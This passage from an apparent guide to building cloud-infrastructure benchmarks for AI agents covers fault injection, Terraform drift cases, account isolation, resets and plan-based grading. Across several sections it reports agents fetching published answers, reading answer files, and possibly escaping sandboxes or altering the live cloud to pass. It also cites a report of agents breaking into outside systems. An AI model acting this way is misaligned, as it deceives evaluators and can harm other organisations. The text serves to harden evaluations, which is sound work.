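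This produced 600 candidates, from which Yang, Guo and colleagues chose 224 to balance the set across eight programming languages and 19 web frameworks. Because this last cut had nothing to do with whether the tasks worked, the drop from 2,000 repositories to 224 tasks doesn't show what share of projects was usable, but it does suggest that a builder should start with far more projects than the benchmark needs. Terraform projects on live accounts are likely to yield fewer tasks, because each trial deployment costs money and some projects need a registered domain name or other things that a new account lacks.

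### Defects and symptoms

For repair tasks, Clark and colleagues advise injecting defects and letting them cause the symptoms. A defect is something wrong in the system that an operator could find and correct. A symptom is what users notice or monitoring tools detect, such as slow responses.

The difference matters because the easiest tools to use, chaos-engineering tools, produce symptoms. Companies use them to test how well their systems tolerate disruption, by killing programs, dropping network packets or slowing down processors. If a benchmark builder uses one to drop a fifth of the packets sent to a payment service, the service becomes unreliable even though its code and settings are correct. An agent that investigates the service properly will find nothing to repair, because the only fix is to stop the tool. According to Clark and colleagues, the benchmark MicroRemed takes all its faults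 from one such tool, and six of the 36 repair scenarios in ITBench, another benchmark for operations work, depend on the same tool.

One of the defects SREGym introduces, by contrast, removes an environment variable from the front end of an online astronomy shop, so the front end can't send the requests it needs to. The agent can trace the failed requests to the front end, notice the missing variable and put it back. In the tests, neither Claude Code nor Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, inspected the front end. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the monitoring software.

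For the small Terraform project from earlier, a defect might be a firewall rule that admits traffic on port 444 instead of 443. The matching symptom would be a hidden script that keeps cutting connections to the machine.

Symptoms are still useful as distractions. While the agent works, SREGym briefly pauses unrelated programs or delays network traffic. These disturbances clear up by themselves, but every combination of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults correctly when they were present. Hardware faults are harder to fit to the rule. SREGym imitates a failing disk with software that makes some reads return errors. An agent can't fix a disk and can only identify the cause and presumably move the data elsewhere, so the builder has to decide in advance what counts as a repair.

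### Rule-based and model-written faults in OpenStack

A builder can create faults with a program that applies fixed rules, or have a language model write each one. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares the two methods on OpenStack, open-source software that organisations use to run their own clouds. The study altered two OpenStack services: Nova, which runs virtual machines, and Cinder, which provides disks for them.

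The rule-based tool, ProFIPy, makes small prescribed edits, such as removing a call to another function. The model-written faults came from Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion). De Rosa and colleagues first trained both models on 5,007 real bugs from open-source Python projects, each paired with the correct code. They then gave the models one function at a time and told them to insert a single realistic fault. A model had three tries to produce altered code that could run, but nothing checked whether it had made only one change.

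This gave 122 trials, 43 with ProFIPy and 79 with the models. In each trial, they deployed one altered function, then started a virtual machine, attached a disk, wrote data and read it back, restarted the machine and deleted everything. They recorded whether the altered code ran, which errors appeared to the user and in the logs, and whether the machine and disk worked.

The fairest comparison covers the 37 functions that all three injectors managed to alter. ProFIPy's faults caused a visible failure in 19 of them, DeepSeek's in 18 and Qwen's in 22. These totals are similar, but the kinds of failure differ. In the 20 shared Nova functions, ProFIPy's faults crashed the service at start-up once, DeepSeek's six times and Qwen's five times. ProFIPy's faults also caused seven silent failures, in which the service reported success but left something unusable, while DeepSeek's caused two and Qwen's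 four.

De Rosa and colleagues attribute this to the size of the edits. ProFIPy usually changes one expression or statement, so the program keeps running and passes bad data to other services. The models often rewrote several statements, which was more likely to stop the service. But a model can also use the surrounding code to create a subtle fault that no rule covers. One of Qwen's faults made a request to attach a disk return success even though the disk didn't work, and the problem appeared only when the test tried to write to the disk.

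Silent failures are probably more useful in a benchmark than crashes at start-up, because a crash leaves an error message that points towards its cause. The study didn't test this, as no agent tried to repair the faults. The numbers are also small, and both models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may be better at keeping an edit narrow when told to.

In 57 of the 122 trials, nothing visibly failed. In six of these, the altered code never ran. In the other 51 it ran, but OpenStack tolerated the error, the fault affected something the test didn't exercise, or the new code was equivalent to the old. An agent can't repair a fault that has no effect, and a successful deployment doesn't show whether a fault has one. A builder should therefore run a realistic workload on every altered version and discard those that behave normally.

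A fault's location mattered as well as its wording. When the two models altered the same function, the type of failure matched in only 55 percent of cases for Nova and 71 percent for Cinder, while how far the damage spread matched in 80 and 88 percent. Builders who want faults that cross from one service to another should therefore choose locations carefully, because a cleverer edit to a well-protected function may have little effect.

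De Rosa and colleagues recommend letting a model propose faults while ordinary programs check their size, deploy them and confirm that they have an effect. The builder should save the prompt, the settings and the exact edit, and turn the most useful faults into fixed rules. Changes made by hand can also include unplanned edits. Four of the nine handmade changes to lab12 also removed settings that control how Terraform replaces a resource, which are unrelated to the change that the mutation's name describes.

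### Why many variants are not many tasks

A generator can produce thousands of cases that test the same few skills. Of SREGym's 3,623 combinations, 3,475 come from applying 25 general Kubernetes faults to each of 139 targets. An agent that can find a wrong memory limit in one service can probably find one in another service.

SREGym's scores support this. Clark and colleagues took 34 of their 90 problems from earlier benchmarks, wrote 43 that put similar faults in different applications or components, and wrote 13 with new kinds of failure, such as bad disks and the retry storm in the hotel application. Without distractions, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 61 percent of the older problems, 71 percent of the similar ones and 28 percent of the new ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed 58, 61 and 15 percent. Both agents did at least as well on the similar problems as on the older ones,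 but much worse on the new kinds of failure.

NSync's cases overlap too. Five of the 90 runbooks remove firewall rules in slightly different ways, and all five are among the 39 that Yang and colleagues applied to lab12. Such repetition matters especially when an agent keeps notes between tasks, as the full version of NSync does. On live-score, the notes raised its single-attempt success rate from 70 to 84 percent. Yang and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because real infrastructure also drifts in recurring ways. But such a score partly measures how similar the cases are, and on flask the notes brought no gain.

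Variants show whether an agent finds a fault reliably or only in one lucky setting, and they make it harder to memorise answers, but they are not independent evidence. If a benchmark's 372 cases come from only five projects, its average score is a weak guide to how an agent would do on a sixth with an unfamiliar structure. Builders should publish results by project and by type of change, and readers should check how many types there are before they look at the number of cases. In line with this, Gao and colleagues plan to choose new tasks for InfraBench by the abilities they require.

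### Public projects and training data

A language model has probably been trained on the base projects, because their code is public. How much this helps the model depends on whether the correct answer is the original project or the altered one.

In a drift task, the agent starts with the original files and has to produce the mutated ones. A model that has memorised the flask project knows the code, but the agent already has those files. The mutated files were new when the builder created them, so mutation does protect against recalled answers here, except in the no-change cases, where the original files are the answer.

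In a repair task, by contrast, the builder damages a public project and the agent has to restore it, so the correct port number or environment variable is in the public repository. ABC-Bench is even more exposed to memorization because the agent has to write the code that was removed, although any other code that passes the tests is also acceptable. SREGym is less exposed than ABC-Bench, since the agent must still discover which setting is wrong, but a model that remembers the original configuration can compare it with the running system and skip much of the diagnosis. This is partly realistic, as engineers often compare a broken system with an earlier version of its files, but the agent won't have a memory of a company's private code.

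The protection also weakens once a builder publishes the mutated files, because later models can train on them and an agent with internet access can download them during a run. In InfraBench's runs, Gao and colleagues found that one agent had fetched the published reference solution twice. They kept the scores and disclosed what had happened.

Researchers can rarely check for contamination directly. De Rosa and colleagues could check their additional training data because they had assembled it. They searched every record for the OpenStack functions they planned to alter and the identifiers of related bug fixes, and found no overlap. The check did not cover the far larger body of text on which Qwen and DeepSeek had originally been trained, and someone who tests a commercial model can't inspect its training data.

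Because mutations are easy to make, a builder can instead write fresh ones for the same projects after a new model appears, then compare the model's scores on the published and unpublished sets. If the two sets are equally hard, a clearly lower score on the fresh set suggests that the model had learned particular answers. Equal scores make that unlikely, but they don't rule out an advantage from knowing the projects or from having practised the same types of change. Testing for an advantage from knowing the projects requires one that has never been public, and few organisations will let outsiders break and publish theirs. A builder can write a project for the purpose and keep it private, but it will lack some of the realism that made open-source projects attractive.

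## Deploying, isolating and resetting the tasks

For each drift case, the builder has to change the cloud without changing the files the agent will receive, and afterwards return the account to its starting state. Yang and colleagues do this by keeping two copies of the project.

### One NSync case from start to finish

One NSync case for the flask project adds a log filter called RootAccUsage, which the agent must find and add to the Terraform files. Preparing this case involves two workspaces, separate folders that each hold Terraform files and a state file.

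1. Terraform deploys the original files from the base workspace. The project's 74 resources now exist on AWS, and the base workspace's state file lists them.
2. The drift workspace holds the mutated files, which also declare the filter. Terraform applies these files to the same infrastructure and creates the filter.
3. The builder collects the log of the change from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records calls to the provider's interfaces.
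4. The builder keeps the state that results from the mutated files as the ground truth.
5. The agent receives the base workspace and the log, and edits the files. The verifier then compares its work with the ground-truth state.
6. Terraform applies the original files from the drift workspace, whose state file lists the filter, and so removes it.

The method works because Terraform tracks only the resources recorded in its state file. The base workspace has no record of the filter, so to the agent it looks the same as one an engineer added by hand. The drift workspace presumably has to start with a copy of the base workspace's state file, because otherwise Terraform would treat all 74 resources as missing and try to create them again.

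The second state file also makes clean-up easier. It lists everything the mutation created, so Terraform can delete those resources when the builder goes back to the original files. If a script had created the filter, no state file would list it, and the builder would need a separate record of what to remove.

In a drift task the agent only has to edit files, so the builder can reuse one deployed mutation for many attempts, restoring only the base folder between them. This is safe only if the agent can't change the cloud. NSync's specialised tools only read the cloud, but every agent in the study also had a general command shell, and the baseline agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the old files. Applying them from the base workspace wouldn't affect the filter, because that workspace's state file doesn't list it. But if a mutation had changed a setting on one of the 74 original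 resources, applying the old files with write access would reverse that change and spoil the case for every later attempt. Agents in drift tasks should therefore get read-only credentials.

### Two admission tests

Yang and colleagues accepted a mutation only if, in tests on AWS, it deployed and the infrastructure then returned to its original configuration.

The deployment test catches errors that a plan can't show. For example, AWS may reject a combination of settings that Terraform accepts, or a name may already be in use. Such errors are likely because a model wrote most of the mutated files.

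Testing the return to the original catches changes that are easy to make but hard to undo. For example, several of the 90 runbooks send logs to a file store. If the mutation creates the store and log files arrive before the clean-up, AWS will not delete it because it is not empty. A builder can configure Terraform in advance to empty the store before deleting it, but must know about the problem to do so.

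Yang and colleagues reset the infrastructure after each mutation and repaired it by hand when necessary. They don't report how often they had to repair it, which matters for estimating the labour. After a failed reset, the next mutation can't start until somebody has fixed the account.

A case that passes both tests can stop working later, because AWS retires software versions and changes its rules. The builder should therefore repeat the tests before each new round of evaluation. Otherwise, if a mutation no longer deploys, every agent would appear to fail it.

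### Making a no-change case

The builder makes a no-change case by applying the mutated files and then the original ones before the agent starts. The log then contains the calls that made the change and the calls that reversed it.

If the mutation created the RootAccUsage filter, the log of the no-change version would show a call that creates the filter and another that deletes it. NSync handles such pairs by grouping the calls by resource and keeping only changes that last. It can't rely on the order of the log, because audit services collect events from many services and regions separately and may list them out of sequence.

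When events appear out of order in the log, it can be unclear whether a resource still exists. AWS gives every virtual machine a new identifier, so a machine with both a creation and a deletion in the log must be gone. But a log filter is identified by a name its owner chose, which can be reused. If the log contains one creation and one deletion under the same name, the filter may have been created and then removed, or removed and then put back. The agent has to query AWS to find out, and the builder has to make sure the agent's credentials allow the query.

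Mutations that delete something need more care. If the builder restores a deleted virtual machine, the new machine has a new identifier, but the base workspace's state file still holds the old one, so a plan would propose creating a machine that already exists. The case is then no longer a no-change case unless the builder updates the state file. Mutations that add a resource or switch a setting are the safest candidates, since reversing them leaves the original resources in place.

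### How realistic is the log?

Because Terraform makes every change in the NSync benchmark, the audit log shows Terraform's pattern of activity rather than an engineer's. This is the main drawback of injecting drift through mutated files. The method's advantage is that anyone can repeat the change and a program can check the answer.

Many of the calls in the published logs probably come from Terraform, which reads every resource it manages before it applies anything. In each of the five projects, the smallest log has about two calls per resource, such as 90 calls for lab12's 47 resources and 3,692 for mega-mesh's 1,930. The mega-mesh logs also vary little in size, from 3,692 to 3,920 calls, although the number of calls that changed something ranges from 1 to 31. An engineer who changed one setting in the web console would not cause thousands of reads across the project.

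These extra reads probably do little harm to the scores, because a program can filter them out by name, as NSync does before passing the log to its model. The activity missing from the logs matters more. Engineers in an outage try one setting, undo it and try another, often while a colleague is changing something else, whereas Terraform goes straight to the finished state. No log in the benchmark has more than 56 calls that changed anything, but a busy account could produce that many in an hour.

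Yang and colleagues tested NSync's labelling step on a longer, artificial log of 190 such calls. The model labelled the calls much less accurately when it received more than 140 at once, and batches of about 40 used the fewest tokens. Because the test covered only labelling, it doesn't show whether an agent could reconstruct the right files from such a log.

CloudTrail also records who made each call and with what software. In a company, an agent could use this to tell changes made in the console, which need reconciling, from changes made through Terraform, which don't. In the benchmark, both the original deployment and the drift come from Terraform, so this information is useless or even misleading.

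The deployed resources can also differ from those a user would create in the AWS console. When a user creates a small program there, the console normally creates a permissions role for it as well. Mutated files contain such a role only if the model declared it. An agent tested on the benchmark may therefore get little practice at finding the extra resources that console users create without noticing.

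The repeatable method is still better for most cases, but a builder could check its realism on a small sample. An engineer would make 20 or 30 of the same changes through the console, then write and import the matching Terraform code by hand. If agents do much worse on these than on the injected versions, the benchmark's score overstates their ability to handle real drift.

### How aws-bench prepares its accounts

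aws-bench covers a wider range of work than NSync's benchmark, so it can't rely on two Terraform folders. AWS derived its tasks from an analysis of how customers use the cloud, and they include investigation, troubleshooting and building infrastructure. The public set has 134 tasks, according to Classmethod's *I Looked into Why Kiro CLI Failed After Answering with Steps* (2026), one of several trials of aws-bench by a Japanese cloud consultancy.

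Each task belongs to a scenario, which is a set of AWS resources that the benchmark deploys as CDK stacks. A stack is a group of resources that AWS creates and updates together from one template. Several tasks can share a scenario, so the benchmark doesn't have to redeploy the resources for each task.

Each scenario runs in a disposable AWS account within an organisation, which is a group of member accounts under one management account. An engineer who ran the benchmark explains the procedure in Hendry's podcast *Benchmarking AI infrastructure* (2026). The program uses the management account to create a new member account or reuse an existing one, and then to attach a service control policy, a rule that nobody inside the member account can lift. The policy confines the agent to one region (a geographical group of AWS data centres). The permitted region must differ between tasks, because the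 official scenarios that Classmethod examined spread 30 stacks over seven regions.

The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the tester's machine, with credentials limited to the task. aws-bench extends Harbor, an open-source framework for evaluating agents, so it can run Claude Code, Codex and other agents that Harbor supports. According to InfoQ, when the agent finishes, a judging model reads its answer or a program checks the account. The command-line tool then resets the resources.

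This design is harder to run than an ordinary benchmark because the tester needs credentials for the management account, including permission to manage the other accounts, and must pay for resources that remain between runs. Many university groups and engineers in large companies won't be able to get such access. They could instead run a subset in a single account, as Classmethod did with four diagnostic tasks and five stacks. Classmethod's version left out account creation, the official judge and the drift checks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with official ones.

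### A fault planted after deployment

Some faults can't be part of the first deployment, because they would stop the system from being built. In aws-bench's failed-stack task, for example, the agent is told that an update to a stack has failed, and has to explain the cause and how to continue. The stack has to be deployed successfully before an update to it can fail.

The scenario therefore begins with a healthy stack. It contains two functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and two aliases, which are labels that each point to a version of a function. Classmethod's *I Tried the aws-bench Diagnostic Tasks with Almost Zero AWS Costs* (2026) reproduces the setup script, which then breaks the stack in four steps:

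1. It fetches the template from which AWS built the stack.
2. It changes the aliases to point to versions 593 and 268, which don't exist.
3. It updates the stack with automatic rollback switched off, so that AWS leaves the failed update in place.
4. It reads the stack's status and stops with an error unless the status is `UPDATE_FAILED`.

The last step keeps the score valid by confirming that the fault is present. If the update unexpectedly succeeded, or AWS rolled it back, the agent would be asked to explain a failure that wasn't there. Every task with a planted fault should run a check like this immediately before each attempt, since a fault can disappear between setup and the agent's first command.

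The script confirmed that it had created the intended status, but nothing compared that status with the rest of the task. A comment in the scenario's code wrongly gives the status as `UPDATE_ROLLBACK_FAILED`, which requires a different recovery command, and the reference answer appears to contain the same mistake. A builder can reduce the risk of such mismatches by writing the expected state once and generating the check, the instructions and the reference answer from it.

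### Separating the agent from the answers

Classmethod first ran its agent, Kiro, in the folder containing the benchmark's files and let it use every tool. The logs showed that Kiro had consulted scoring materials, including files with the correct answers. Its answers could therefore have come from those materials instead of from investigating AWS.

In the corrected version, the container receives the instructions, Kiro's own login, temporary AWS credentials and an empty folder for the answer. The reference answer and the marking instructions stay outside the container, and the judge reads them after the agent has finished. Drift tasks need the same separation because the mutated files and the second state file contain the solution, so the drift workspace must not be on any disk that the agent can read.

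Material in the account can also reveal the answer. A stack named "broken-alias-test", or a setup script saved in the account's file store, would show an agent where to look. CloudTrail records the setup calls too. Leaving those records visible is realistic in the failed-stack task, because an engineer would consult the record of the failed update. In other tasks, the builder may need to deny access to the part of the log that covers setup.

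### One account or several

An AWS account is a natural boundary for a task. *Building Developer Sandboxes on AWS*, a guide from the software consultancy Chariot Solutions, explains that permissions granted in one account don't affect resources in another. An agent with full control of a test account can delete everything in it but nothing in other accounts, unless someone has granted it cross-account access.

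Tasks in the same account can interfere with each other even when each has its own resources. Of the 90 runbooks behind NSync's mutations, one turns on GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, and another turns on Security Hub, which collects security findings. Both settings apply to the whole account in a region. If two cases running at the same time used the GuardDuty runbook, GuardDuty would already be on for the second. Cases like these have to run one after another or in separate accounts.

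aws-bench accepts some interference by giving each scenario, rather than each task, a clean account. Classmethod ran the failed-stack task 51 times, using 17 models. Two of the answers discussed another stack that belonged to the same scenario and would also share the account in the official version. Neither answer failed for that reason. But if the agents had been allowed to make changes, they might have altered a fault that another task depended on. Builders can let diagnostic tasks share an account, and should give repair tasks their own or run them one at a time with a reset in between.

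Using a new account for every attempt would separate attempts most cleanly, but AWS limits how many accounts an organisation can have and keeps a closed account for 90 days before permanently deleting it. A benchmark with hundreds of attempts will therefore usually have to reuse accounts from a pool.

### Permissions, spending and networks

The agent should have only the permissions that its task requires. Classmethod told Kiro not to change any resources and gave it a read-only role, which AWS enforces even if Kiro ignores the instruction. Repair and building tasks need permission to make changes, but the benchmark builder can still limit those permissions to certain services, regions and machine sizes. These limits need testing with a reference solution, because an agent that lacks a necessary permission will fail regardless of its ability.

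The ability to change permissions needs the tightest limits. An agent that can create roles may be able to create a more powerful one and use it to get around the restrictions on its original credentials. A service control policy still applies to the new role, but it doesn't restrict the management account. No task should therefore run in that account, and only the program that creates the accounts should hold its credentials. A separate organisation for the benchmark is safer still, because a mistake with those credentials can't affect the company's production systems.

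Several tools limit spending by lending out cloud accounts with a budget. In Disposable Cloud Environment (DCE), a user leases an account with a budget and an expiry date, according to the tool's *Concepts* documentation. When the budget is spent or the lease expires, DCE destroys everything in the account and returns the account to the pool. AWS offers a similar system, Innovation Sandbox, with spending controls and automatic policy enforcement.

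A budget can be slow to stop spending because AWS updates its billing figures only a few times a day. An agent that starts 50 large machines could run up a substantial bill before the budget triggers. Quotas and policies that forbid expensive machine types work immediately. The builder should also record when a spending limit ends an attempt, since a reset in the middle of a task will otherwise look as if the agent deleted its own work.

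Network limits have to cover both the container and the cloud account. The container needs to reach AWS and the service that runs the model. If it can reach the whole internet, the agent can download published solutions, as one did in InfraBench. An agent that is allowed to create virtual machines can also get around the container's limits by starting one with internet access and working from there. The builder can prevent this by forbidding new internet gateways or routing all traffic through a filter. Tasks that require a public web service will need an exception.

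If the container runs on a rented AWS machine, the builder should also block its access to the metadata service, a local address from which programs can obtain the machine's credentials. Those credentials may give much more access than the agent's. Agents have already left test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

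### How leftovers change the result

According to InfoQ, AWS warns aws-bench users that leftover state can cause unwanted passes and random failures. The table shows how this happens and what a builder can check.

| What remains | Effect on the next attempt | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A repair by the previous agent | An agent that does nothing passes | Confirm the fault just before the attempt |
| A resource the previous agent created | A test for its existence passes, or creating it again fails because the name is taken | Compare the account's resources with a list saved after a clean deployment |
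| A deleted secret or encryption key in its waiting period | Deployment may fail because the name is still reserved | Use new names for each attempt |
| Old private networks or public addresses | AWS refuses to create more because the account has reached its quota | Record usage before deployment |
| Log entries from an earlier repair | The agent can read how another agent solved the task | Use a fresh account or restrict access to old logs |

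Quotas are an easily overlooked cause of deployment failures. AWS allows five private networks per region by default. A project like lab12, which creates several, may deploy once and then fail the next time because the previous copy still exists. The failure depends on which case ran before, so it seems random to anyone who looks only at the scores.

Resources left over from earlier attempts can mislead an agent without causing an error. In one aws-bench task, the agent has to find where a network's traffic records are going. The scenario includes two log groups that look like the destination but aren't. A log group left over from an earlier attempt would add an unintended third false lead, making the task slightly harder for later agents.

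Logs are the hardest leftovers to remove. CloudTrail keeps a searchable history of management calls for 90 days, even if every resource in the account is deleted. In a reused account, an agent with access to this history could find the exact calls an earlier agent used to repair the same fault. NSync's builder also has to separate the log entries for each case. CloudTrail can deliver events late, so collecting the log too soon may miss part of the drift. If the period starts too early, the log will include the clean-up from the previous case. Leaving a few minutes between cases and filtering by the time of each call reduces both errors.

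The agent may also carry state between runs. The full version of NSync keeps a file of notes for each project, which the builder must empty before an independent run. Otherwise, the agent starts the second run with notes on the same cases.

### Resetting an account and checking that it worked

To reset a task, a builder can either undo the known change, which is faster, or delete everything and deploy again. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes agent-breakage, a test system in which each program that injects a fault also returns an undo step that runs when the scenario ends. But an undo step written in advance covers only the builder's change, so if the agent restarted the wrong service or deleted an unrelated setting while looking for the fault, that damage remains.

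Terraform has the same weakness. Applying the original files doesn't remove anything the agent created through another tool, and a plan run afterwards can show no changes even though those leftovers still exist.

Deleting everything takes longer, partly because one pass is rarely enough. Innovation Sandbox uses AWS Nuke, which deletes every type of resource it supports. As AWS's *Account Cleaner components* explains, some deletions fail because another resource still depends on the target, and the clean-up itself can create database snapshots and logs. The system therefore repeats the process until three passes succeed, a number that users can change. If the clean-up fails, the system reports it and removes the account from the pool. This last feature is worth copying, because a smaller pool is better than one containing an account that couldn't be cleaned.

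An account may still contain resources even after three successful passes, because AWS Nuke skips resources that it doesn't support or that the administrator has protected. The builder can save a list of resources from a newly created account and compare it with the list after each reset. The comparison has to cover every region the agent could use, along with account-wide settings, roles and quotas.

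A builder can use scores to find leftovers that the list missed. Yang and colleagues presented their cases in arbitrary order in three separate runs to reduce any bias from the order. A builder who also records which case came before each attempt can see whether a task fails mainly after a particular case. The builder can also repeat a sample of tasks in new accounts with the same agent. Scores normally vary somewhat because agents don't behave identically each time, but a clear gap between scores in new and reused accounts suggests a faulty reset.

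When the environment fails anyway, builders should record the failure separately from the agent's mistakes. Odmark and colleagues reserve a category called "framework-error" for runs in which the fault injector or a checking program crashed before the agent could act, and exclude those runs from claims about ability. Runs that fail later should not be excluded automatically, because an agent can also break the environment while working, and leaving those runs out would hide its worst errors. Builders should also be cautious with a setting in the same system that lets a scenario count a check as passed when the monitoring system it depends on can't be reached. The setting prevents a missing tool from invalidating a test, but on a cluster where monitoring is supposed to run, an agent could pass the check by taking the monitoring system down.

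## Comparing the result with the ground-truth state

In a drift task, the agent produces a folder of edited Terraform files. NSync's verifier grades them by running `terraform plan` against the state that the builder saved after deploying the mutated files. That deployment put the cloud in the correct condition, so any change the plan proposes points to a mistake in the agent's files.

### How NSync's verifier works

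The verifier needs the agent's files, the ground-truth state file and access to the live AWS resources. Terraform takes each resource in the state file, reads its current settings from AWS and compares them with the files. The proposed actions show what went wrong:

- If the plan would create something, the files declare a resource that doesn't exist, perhaps because the mutation deleted it.
- If it would change something, the files contain a wrong setting.
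- If it would destroy something, the files leave out a resource that exists.

Yang and colleagues set two conditions for a pass. First, every resource created outside Terraform must appear in the files, ready for import. Second, every resource that Terraform already managed must match the ground-truth state, and the files must no longer declare anything the mutation deleted. The plan may therefore contain only the required imports. There is no partial credit, so an agent that records nine changes out of ten fails.

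The same rule works for cases that require no change. The ground-truth state then describes the original infrastructure, so untouched files produce an empty plan, and an agent fails if it adds a resource or alters a setting.

### Import and moved blocks

An import block connects a declaration in the files with a resource that already exists. Suppose the engineer in the small Terraform project started a second machine from the web console, and AWS gave it the identifier `i-efgh5678`. A correct repair could add these lines:

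```
import {
  to = aws_instance.worker
  id = "i-efgh5678"
}

resource "aws_instance" "worker" {
  ami                    = "ami-0123456789abcdef0"
  instance_type          = "t3.micro"
  subnet_id              = aws_subnet.main.id
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
}
```

Without the import block, Terraform would create another machine. According to HashiCorp's *import block reference*, the `to` line must match a resource block, and the identifier must be known when the plan runs. The identifier's format depends on the resource type. A machine's identifier is a short code, but the firewall rule in HashiCorp's drift tutorial has the identifier `sg-04c74100cc8b9fc8c_ingress_tcp_8080_8080_0.0.0.0/0`, which combines the firewall's ID, the direction of traffic, the protocol, the first and last port, and the permitted addresses.

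The agent chose the name `worker`. The same machine might be named `second` in the mutated files, and the agent can't discover that name because it exists only in Terraform files and a state file that the agent never sees. But Terraform tracks resources by these names. According to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, when a name changes, Terraform by default plans to destroy the resource under the old name and create one under the new name. Here, the plan would import the machine as `worker` and destroy it as `second`. For this kind of reason, HashiCorp warns against giving one real resource two names.

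A correct repair would then fail over a label. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues' verifier detects when the agent has declared the right resource under a different name, and inserts a moved block:

```
moved {
  from = aws_instance.second
  to   = aws_instance.worker
}
```

Terraform now treats the recorded machine as if it had always been called `worker` and no longer proposes deleting it. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they detect a match. The obvious way is to compare identifiers, since `i-efgh5678` appears in both the agent's import block and the ground-truth state.

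Moved blocks also help when the agent organises the files differently. One of the handmade changes to lab12 turns single machines into numbered sets, each declared in one block, but an agent might write a separate block for each new machine. A moved block can then map `aws_instance.server[1]`, the second machine in a set, to `aws_instance.worker`.

### The small project with numbers

Suppose the mutation makes both of the engineer's changes to the small project, adding the firewall rule for port 22 and the second machine. The base state file still lists the original four resources. The ground-truth state file lists five, and its firewall has two rules.

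The table shows what a plan would propose for five possible results, using each state file in turn. It leaves out the zeros.

| The agent's files | Plan against the base state | Plan against the ground-truth state |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes, with an import block | 1 to import | No changes |
| The same, but with another name for the machine | 1 to import | 1 to import, 1 to destroy; no changes to resources after the verifier adds a moved block |
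| The new firewall rule, but no second machine | No changes | 1 to destroy |
| Untouched | 1 to change | 1 to change, 1 to destroy |
| Both changes, but no import block | 1 to add | No changes |

The third row shows why the base state file can't serve as the ground truth. Terraform looks up only the resources listed in its state file, and the base state doesn't list the second machine. An agent that missed that machine would get an empty plan and pass. Checking against the base state would still catch a wrong setting or a deletion, but it would miss additions, and many of NSync's cases involve additions.

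HashiCorp's drift tutorial contains a less obvious version of this problem. After the reader attaches a new firewall to the machine, the plan shows a change to the machine's list of firewalls but has no entry for the new firewall itself. An agent could copy the firewall's identifier into the machine's block and get an empty plan, even though Terraform still wouldn't manage the firewall. Planning the agent's configuration against a ground-truth state that lists the firewall would expose this, because the plan would propose to destroy the firewall.

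### Two wordings of the criterion

Yang and colleagues describe the pass criterion in slightly different ways. They permit "no changes other than the required 'import' actions" when describing the method, but require a plan with no differences when describing the metrics and no planned changes in the appendix.

For most repairs, these are equivalent. According to HashiCorp's *Import*, importing a resource to a name that the state file already contains has no effect. Once the names match, the ground-truth state already contains the second machine, so the plan lists no import.

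But the last row of the table shows that a plan against the ground-truth state is empty even if the agent declares the machine and forgets the import block, so the comparison misses the mistake. An engineer who applied those files from the base workspace would get a third machine and a larger bill. The comparison may also miss a wrong identifier, because Terraform doesn't need to look up a machine that is already in the state. Yang and colleagues require resources to be ready for import, so their verifier may include a separate check for this, but they don't describe one.

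A builder can close the gap by running two plans. The first runs against the ground-truth state to catch a missing machine, and it should propose no resource changes. The second runs against the base state to catch a missing or faulty import block, and it should propose only one import for each resource that the mutation added.

The verifier should also read the list of proposed actions instead of relying on the exit code. A plan that contains only an import isn't empty, so a script that accepts only the exit code for "no changes" would reject a correct repair. If a plan stops with an error, the builder should count it as the agent's failure only after ruling out a fault in the environment, such as an expired password.

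### When the agent can change the cloud

Because a plan reads the live account, an agent with permission to change that account can also change its own grade. Suppose the only mutation is the firewall rule for port 22, and the agent applies the original files. Terraform removes the rule from the real firewall. The verifier's plan then shows one rule in the cloud and the same rule in the files, so the agent passes even though it removed the change it was supposed to record.

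Read-only credentials prevent this. As a second safeguard, the builder can run the plan with `-refresh=false`, so Terraform compares the files with the saved state without updating that state first. HashiCorp warns that such a plan can be incomplete or incorrect because it ignores outside changes, but the builder wants to ignore them here, and the agent can't alter a state file stored out of its reach.

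Saved states also have a weakness, because some of their values come from the mutated files and not from AWS. When a Terraform file declares an encryption key, for example, it can set how many days AWS should wait before deleting the key. AWS doesn't report this number for a key in normal use, so an agent that inspects the key can't discover it. NSync wrote itself a note to remove this setting from imported keys if it causes drift. That is sensible in the agent's own workspace, but a ground-truth state made by applying the mutated files may contain the setting, and the plan would then propose a change. A builder can find such values in advance by importing each new resource into an empty state file and comparing the result with the saved state. The verifier should ignore differences that the agent couldn't have discovered.

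### What NSync and the baseline agent scored

Yang and colleagues tested three agents on the 372 cases. All three used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and received the project's files and the logged calls that had changed something. The baseline agent could read and edit files and run shell commands, including Terraform's. NSync also had specialised tools and a file of notes that it kept between cases. The third agent was NSync without the notes.

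The measure was pass@3, the share of cases that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts. The last column gives the share that an agent would pass without editing anything. This share is inferred from the numbers of no-change cases and is not a published result.

| Project | Cases | Baseline | NSync without notes | NSync | No edits (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lab12 | 96 | 89% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
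| flask | 94 | 64% | 95% | 97% | 43% |
| ssm3 | 103 | 74% | 92% | 97% | 24% |
| live-score | 61 | 57% | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| mega-mesh | 18 | 72% | 94% | 94% | 0% |
| Overall | 372 | 71% | 95% | 97% | 28% |

NSync's advantage was smallest on lab12, where every agent did well, and largest on live-score, where the baseline solved just over half of the cases. Retries helped the baseline most. On a single attempt, it averaged 49 percent and NSync averaged 80 percent.

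The baseline's trouble came partly from the plan command, which the verifier also uses. A plan proposes to undo the engineer's changes, so an agent handling drift has to work out the opposite. Plans are also long, with many values that Terraform can't know until it has applied the changes. According to Yang and colleagues, this text filled the model's working memory, which forced the agent to summarise and lose useful details. This helps explain why the agent sometimes decided to apply the old files.

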